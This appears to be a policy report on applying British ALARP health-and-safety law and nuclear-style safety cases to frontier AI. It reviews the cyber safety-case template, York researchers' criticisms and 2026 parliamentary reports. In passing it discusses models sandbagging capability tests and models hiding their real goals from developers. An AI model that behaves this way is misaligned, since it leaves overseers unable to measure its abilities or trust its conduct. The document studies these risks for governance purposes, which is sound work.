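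They tested the network on 246 images. It wrongly passed 2 of 64 cracked welds, 7 of 45 porous ones, and none of the 60 with "lack of penetration", where the metal has not fused all the way through. They then compared three ways of inspecting welds: a human inspector alone, the network alone, and the network referring the two more serious kinds of defect to the inspector. The inspector, whom they assumed to be perfect, costs £350 per image. The table gives the expected cost per image of each method, including repairs and later failures.

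| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network with referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The best choice depends on what share of welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the network with referrals is cheapest once about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound. On a job with 1,000 welds, it would cost about £109,000 less than the inspector if 90 per cent were sound, and about £88,000 more if 80 per cent were.

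The last row of the table shows how the method accounts for limited evidence. The network caught all 60 welds with lack of penetration, but 60 successes don't prove that it never misses one. The researchers' statistical model still gives about a 1 in 64 chance of a miss. Because a failure costs £97,500 on average, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per weld.

They also calculated when to stop testing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth £5,107. If further tests cost more than that, they consider the model risk ALARP. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, whereas a gross disproportion factor of 10 would require the operator to pay up to £51,070 for the same knowledge. The paper therefore uses "ALARP" for a weaker duty than the one in the regulators' guidance, even though some of its authors work for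 HSE.

For safety auditors, they recommend five steps:

- find out which decisions depend on the model;
- check how the company looked for possible failures and measured their probability;
- match the amount of testing to the possible consequences;
- make sure that named people are responsible for the model;
- record why further reduction in risk would be disproportionate.

Di Francesco and colleagues believe the method applies wherever a model informs high-consequence decisions. That is plausible for a company that uses a frontier model for one defined job, such as reading these X-rays. The model's developer has a harder task, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model and some users will try to get round its safeguards. The X-ray example involves only four possible weld states and nobody trying to fool the network.

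### Whether the 1974 Act already applies

AI developers with staff in Britain may already have an ALARP duty under section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which makes no exception for software. According to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the section applies only if the conduct of an employer's or self-employed person's business creates a risk to the health or safety of someone other than their employees.

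An AI company with an office in London meets the first condition. If its model could help a stranger make a nerve agent, it probably meets the second. Whether it meets the third is much less certain. The company might argue that the risk comes from the attacker's crime. A prosecutor could answer that the company chose the training data, runs the model on its own servers and can cut off any user. HSE says that the answer depends on the facts of each case, and that control over the place and conditions of work is very important but not always decisive. A company that has published its model's weights has given up most of that control. One that trains its models abroad could also argue that the risk arises outside Britain.

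The Act applies more clearly to developers when they supply AI for use at work. Section 6 requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers to ensure that articles for use at work are safe. In a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government confirmed that this duty "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The supplier must devise tests good enough to show that its product is safe. Highways Magazine reported that directors could face up to two years in prison, but quoted a health and safety lawyer, Michael Appleby, calling the provision on directors "hard to prosecute".

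HSE's statement on AI also concentrates on workplaces. HSE regulates AI that affects health and safety where it is the enforcing authority, and AI in machinery and other products for use at work. Employers must assess the risks of such AI, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. In *What role does AI have in the future of health and safety?*, the law firm Foot Anstey likewise describes the duty as applying to workplace AI systems. HSE adds a broader category, AI that affects its role "to protect people and places", but gives no example of a developer whose model endangers the general public. It plans to publish new guidance on how the law applies to AI in 2026/27.

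As worded, section 3 could therefore support a case against a frontier developer, but HSE has shown no sign of planning one. Others doubt that existing law is enough. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee, made up of MPs and peers, focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator.

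Ritchie made a similar complaint in August in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Britain regulates AI mainly at the point of use, and Ritchie wants safety requirements for the most powerful models, including compulsory tests before release. He thinks the Seoul principles could largely meet that need. But if Parliament enacted them as they stand, companies would have a legal limit on risk that they had set themselves, and no legal duty to reduce risk below it. To create that duty, Parliament would have to add the phrase it used in 1974, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

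## UK-led safety cases for AI: what they took from British practice

In Britain's most hazardous industries, companies write safety cases so that others can check whether they have met their duty to do everything reasonably practicable. In each one, the company argues step by step that its system is safe and backs the argument with evidence. In 2024 AI researchers, some of them in the British government, began to adapt safety cases for frontier AI. This borrowing is much easier to trace than the word "intolerable", because the researchers cited British practice and quoted a British definition.

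### From nuclear licences to a defence definition

Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Offshore oil and gas followed after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit safety cases to the regulator, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this compulsory.

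Before safety cases, companies in hazardous industries mostly showed that they were safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because it did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. An operator could fit the valve that the rules required without considering what would happen if a repair crew removed it. Safety cases have since spread to railways, military equipment, software and self-driving cars.

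AI researchers usually quote the definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition includes neither a limit on risk nor ALARP, so someone who knew only the definition would not know that British engineers understand "safe" to include both.

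### What a British safety case has to show

In British practice, the safety case has to show that the risk is within the limits and that no further reasonably practicable measure remains. The chemical plant's nearest neighbour has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, which is below HSE's limit for the public and so meets the first requirement. The operator must then describe what else it could have done, such as adding an automatic shut-off valve, storing less gas or moving the tank, and explain why the cost of each measure it did not adopt would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

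Because of the second point, regulators expect the operator to start the safety case during design and keep it up to date until the plant closes. Moving a tank on a drawing costs almost nothing, while moving it after construction may cost millions. An operator who first thinks about safety when the plant is finished will find most of the good options too expensive, and may have no record of why the designers rejected them.

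### How AI researchers adopted the idea

In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They introduced the safety case as a method that six British industries already used, and described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried;
- control: the model might be capable of it, but the safeguards around it would prevent it;
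- trustworthiness: the model could do it but reliably behaves well;
- deference: other AI systems that people have reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

In October, Buhl and her colleagues at GovAI set out how a company or a regulator might use such arguments. They divided a safety case into four parts: the conditions in which it applies, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments, and the evidence. The developer would write it, an independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would then decide whether to release the model.

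GovAI's proposal keeps two features of British regulation. A reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, much as the 1974 Act makes an employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The developer also chooses its own methods. Buhl and colleagues think this freedom suits frontier AI, because regulators don't yet know which precautions to require, and the few companies involved have the expertise and can afford the work.

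A safety case would also fill a gap in the frontier safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. A framework sets out a company's policy for all its models, while a safety case covers one model in one setting. Besides showing that it had followed its framework, the company would have to explain why a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release, which companies often just assume in their frameworks.

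The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. AISI quoted the defence definition of a safety case and announced that it would write "sketches". In these, researchers set out the argument they expect to make for a future model and guess at evidence that doesn't exist yet. AISI did not think anyone could write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, partly because researchers disagreed about whether such models would try to get round their safeguards.

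### The cyber template, from top claim to evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Three of its authors were at GovAI and four at AISI. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until test results can support them. The table follows one branch of the argument and gives the standard the developer has to meet at each level.

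| Level | Claim | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model poses no unacceptable risk | "Unacceptable", not defined |
| 1 | It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | "Unacceptable", not defined |
| 2 | Neither familiar nor new kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk | "Unacceptable", not defined |
| 3 | The model can't raise an attacker to a higher level of skill | The abilities of a "cybersecurity apprentice" |
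| 4 | Attackers who use the model do poorly on test tasks | A score based on what apprentices achieve |
| 5 | The tasks and the score reflect real attacks | Experiments and expert judgement |
| 6 | The methods of testing suit the danger | Expert judgement |
| 7 | The model scored too low, and testers got the best out of it | Test results and independent review |

At the top level, the developer divides the risk into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and writes a separate safety case for each. It also has to argue that the combined risk is acceptable, even if each risk is acceptable on its own.

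The developer then separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new ones. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so for new kinds the developer relies on monitoring how people use the model, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that these measures could fail because the harm might come too fast for the developer to respond, or because a company has strong financial reasons not to withdraw its product.

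For familiar attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a "technical non-expert" who uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. They must show that the model can't make such a person as effective as an apprentice. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

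That convenient inference may fail, because a skilled attacker could get useful help from a model where a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. The developer can partly check for this with automated tests in which the model works as an agent, with suitable tools and little or no human help.

The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the person or model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set measures skill at discovering flaws and another measures skill at exploiting them. To set the pass mark, researchers would ideally find out how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals. A developer under commercial pressure might also choose tasks that its model is bad at, so Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the choice of tasks.

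Finally, the developer reports the scores and argues that they reflect the model's full ability. Scores could be too low because testers wrote poor instructions or left out useful tools, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. For the most demanding cases, testers should keep improving the instructions, tools and additional training until further effort makes little difference. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag, but they included the possibility because later models might.

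Suppose, with invented scores, that non-experts solve 10 tasks out of 100 by themselves and apprentices solve 40. With the model's help, non-experts solve 30. The inability argument succeeds because they still score below the apprentices, even though the model has tripled their score. The template leaves the pass mark open, so a more cautious developer could set it at 20, and the same model would fail.

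The scores also measure skill, not the number of attacks. If a model let each attacker carry out ten times as many simple attacks, expected harm could rise tenfold with no change in skill. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on the scale and frequency of attacks.

### Where a tolerability criterion would go

A statement of how much risk is too much, such as HSE's limit, would belong at the top of this argument. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left it undefined. They thought nobody could yet reliably compare the risk from frontier AI with a numerical limit, and that attaching test scores to one would make the methods look more rigorous than they were. They also regarded the choice of limit as a value judgement for someone else to make after considering the benefits of AI.

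A few weeks earlier, Buhl and colleagues had defined unacceptable risk in their own example as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is a hundred times stricter than HSE's criterion for large accidents when the criterion is scaled to 1,000 deaths in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. The number was only an illustration, and the accompanying evidence, such as test results, expert opinion and a report from people who had attacked the system, could not establish a risk that low.

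A small chance that the argument is wrong would be enough to defeat such a claim. Suppose a developer concludes that the risk is 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten independent claims should be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true. The cyber template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should assign probabilities.

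The template also leaves out ALARP. A British version would need a second claim, that no further reasonably practicable measure remains, supported by a list of the measures the developer had considered and its reasons for rejecting some. It would need this claim even with an inability argument, which is meant to show that the model is safe enough without any safeguards. In the example where non-experts' scores tripled, a British inspector would still ask whether the developer could cheaply block requests for help with attacks.

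Buhl and colleagues describe HSE's three regions, which they present as a common arrangement in other industries. They say a developer must take "all reasonable mitigations" in the middle region, but they don't mention gross disproportion. They call the lowest region "acceptable" and say it needs no further precautions, whereas in Britain the legal duty continues even there. More importantly, they offer the three regions as one of several possible objectives. They treat "safe enough" as equivalent to "does not pose unacceptable risk", so a developer can complete a safety case by showing only that the risk is below a limit.

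AI researchers therefore adopted the British form of argument but treated the British standard as optional. That choice matters more as models improve. OpenAI's Astra has met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is unable to help with serious attacks. A safety case for such a model has to depend on safeguards, and a developer can nearly always add another. Without something like ALARP, the reviewer has no principle for deciding when the developer may stop adding them.

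### York's criticism

Safety engineers at the University of York have criticised the AI work for departing too far from the practice it cites. Feakins and colleagues reviewed papers and company policies from what they call the "alignment" community, including the three described above. They object mainly that developers train a model, test it, and only then argue that it is safe to release.

They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for instance by checking what happens when one hits a bird, but these tests are only part of the evidence, because an engine's safety comes from decisions that engineers made throughout its design. For an AI model, the earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to choose a design whose reasoning people can read, and a safety case that covers only release can omit both.

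This criticism is closely connected with ALARP, although the York researchers don't put it that way. It may be practicable to remove dangerous material before training but not to remove the resulting knowledge from a finished model. A developer that begins its safety case after training has already missed the chance to take the best measure, so it can honestly report that no reasonable measure remains.

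They also find too little analysis of hazards. A safety engineer normally lists the possible sources of harm, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and keeps a log of what has been done about it. The AI papers mostly start with a few catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues, for example, defined a catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions. An engineer following ordinary safety practice would log it as soon as somebody noticed it.

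A more technical complaint is that Goemans and colleagues support the cyber template's claim about new kinds of attack with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, but don't argue why that evidence is enough. This omission matters because a company could have excellent monitoring and still be too slow, which is the failure Goemans and colleagues warn about.

The York researchers conclude from these complaints that AI researchers can't justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries unless they also adopt those industries' methods. AI researchers who don't, they argue, should find another name for what they are doing.

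This argument is convincing as a point about reputation. A company shouldn't benefit from the good name of nuclear safety cases if it has done none of the work that earned it. The argument is less convincing as a reason to give up AI safety cases, because researchers have carried over some of the methods: the structured notation, the independent review and the burden of proof. Safety cases could also be useful regardless of their history, because they expose assumptions that a company would otherwise leave unstated.

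### York's alternative

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York had published their own approach in 2025, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 criticism with two others. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it connects the technical evidence about a model with the people and organisations that use it. It is grounded in established safety practice, including attention to context and precautions in proportion to the risk.

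If a hospital used an AI model to help prioritise patients, the cyber template would cover only what the model could do for an attacker. The BIG argument would also cover whether nurses can tell when the model is wrong, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and who is responsible if it fails. That makes the BIG argument closer to a British safety case, which covers a particular installation and the people who run it.

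The disadvantage is that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know about most of the hospitals, banks and schools that will use it. The developer could write a BIG argument for one product, but hardly for every use of the model. The cyber template has a narrow focus partly because of this problem.

In 2026 Feakins and colleagues sketched a shorter argument about two dangers: a model that hides its real goals, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they included evidence from development, deployment and the period after release, which corrects the fault they found in the other papers. But their top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is absolute and does not state a level of risk.

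### What the AI researchers can say in reply

Some of the papers that York criticised already contained partial answers. Buhl and colleagues described a safety case as a living document, which the developer should sketch while designing the model, use to choose safeguards, and update after release whenever somebody finds a new way round them. Their example safety case allows for some additional training and a year of expected improvements in how people use the model. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, but consider the discussion too brief.

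AISI also included training in its definition of a safety case from the start. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, its researchers map the risks from autonomous AI with techniques from nuclear power and aviation. One is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the controls on a system could fail even if every part works properly. Both are standard forms of hazard analysis, so the criticism applies better to the published templates than to AISI's work as a whole.

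Goemans and colleagues write that the existing literature on safety cases "does not necessarily transfer well" to frontier AI. An engineer can explain why a valve closes, but nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. Users also keep finding new purposes for a model, unlike a reactor, which has one purpose. Goemans and colleagues think the central difficulty is knowing whether a list of dangers is complete, and they don't claim to have solved it.

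The two groups also want safety cases for different purposes. A nuclear operator writes one to get permission to run a plant. AISI uses its sketches mainly to find gaps in what researchers know and decide which experiments to do next. A sketch with large gaps can therefore succeed as a research plan, even though it would fail as a licence application. This is a good defence of AISI's sketches, but it would not excuse a company that published a document with the same gaps to justify releasing a model.

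### Safety cases as paper exercises

British experience also shows that a complete and official safety case can be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent Nimrod Review of 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

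Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would look for dangers instead of collecting reasons for confidence. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. Clymer and his colleagues revived it for AI in a different form, suggesting that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides. The York researchers object that risk cases were never meant to be used this way. But their original purpose is a weak reason to reject the new one, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has at least as much reason to believe in its product as the Nimrod team did.

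Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, wanted companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He thought safety cases were bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks, throughout development. They think Greenblatt correctly described a bad safety case. The Nimrod example supports both sides, because its safety case was bad but was produced under a system meant to prevent bad ones.

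Anthropic has since moved closer to Greenblatt's proposal. In 2024 it planned to make an "affirmative case" for the safety of its most capable future models, but it now publishes Risk Reports. A company that must conclude that its model is safe may stretch the evidence to do so. If it only has to estimate the risk, it can admit that the risk is high, but it may then release the model anyway.

Fingleton's 2025 review of nuclear regulation contains a related complaint, that companies write safety cases for the regulator. A document written to satisfy an inspector tends to grow, because omissions are more likely to prompt questions than additions, and it may become too long for the people who run the plant to use. AI companies don't yet have a regulator to satisfy in this way, but a safety case written for investors, customers and journalists might instead leave out too much.

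Nobody has strong evidence about how well safety cases work in general. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Severe accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of industries with and without safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also warn that AI safety cases introduced before there are sound methods and capable reviewers could have unreliable or biased conclusions, and that people could trust them too much.

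### The British position in 2026

No British regulator requires a safety case for a frontier model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to work with companies on voluntary best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Its research on safety cases could contribute to those standards, but companies currently face no penalty for ignoring it.

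AISI moved towards York's position on one point. It wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. A safety case started when the model is ready for release would come too late for those risks.

On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several concern things that a British safety case depends on: a definition of acceptable risk, evidence of safety before release, independent checks on developers' claims, and a power to stop a release. The MPs noted that AISI is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. If a company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe, nobody has to act on AISI's view.

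The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That decision would supply the standard that Goemans and colleagues left others to set. The MPs recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. If Parliament qualified that duty as it did in 1974, an AI safety case would have to cover both points that British safety cases cover now.
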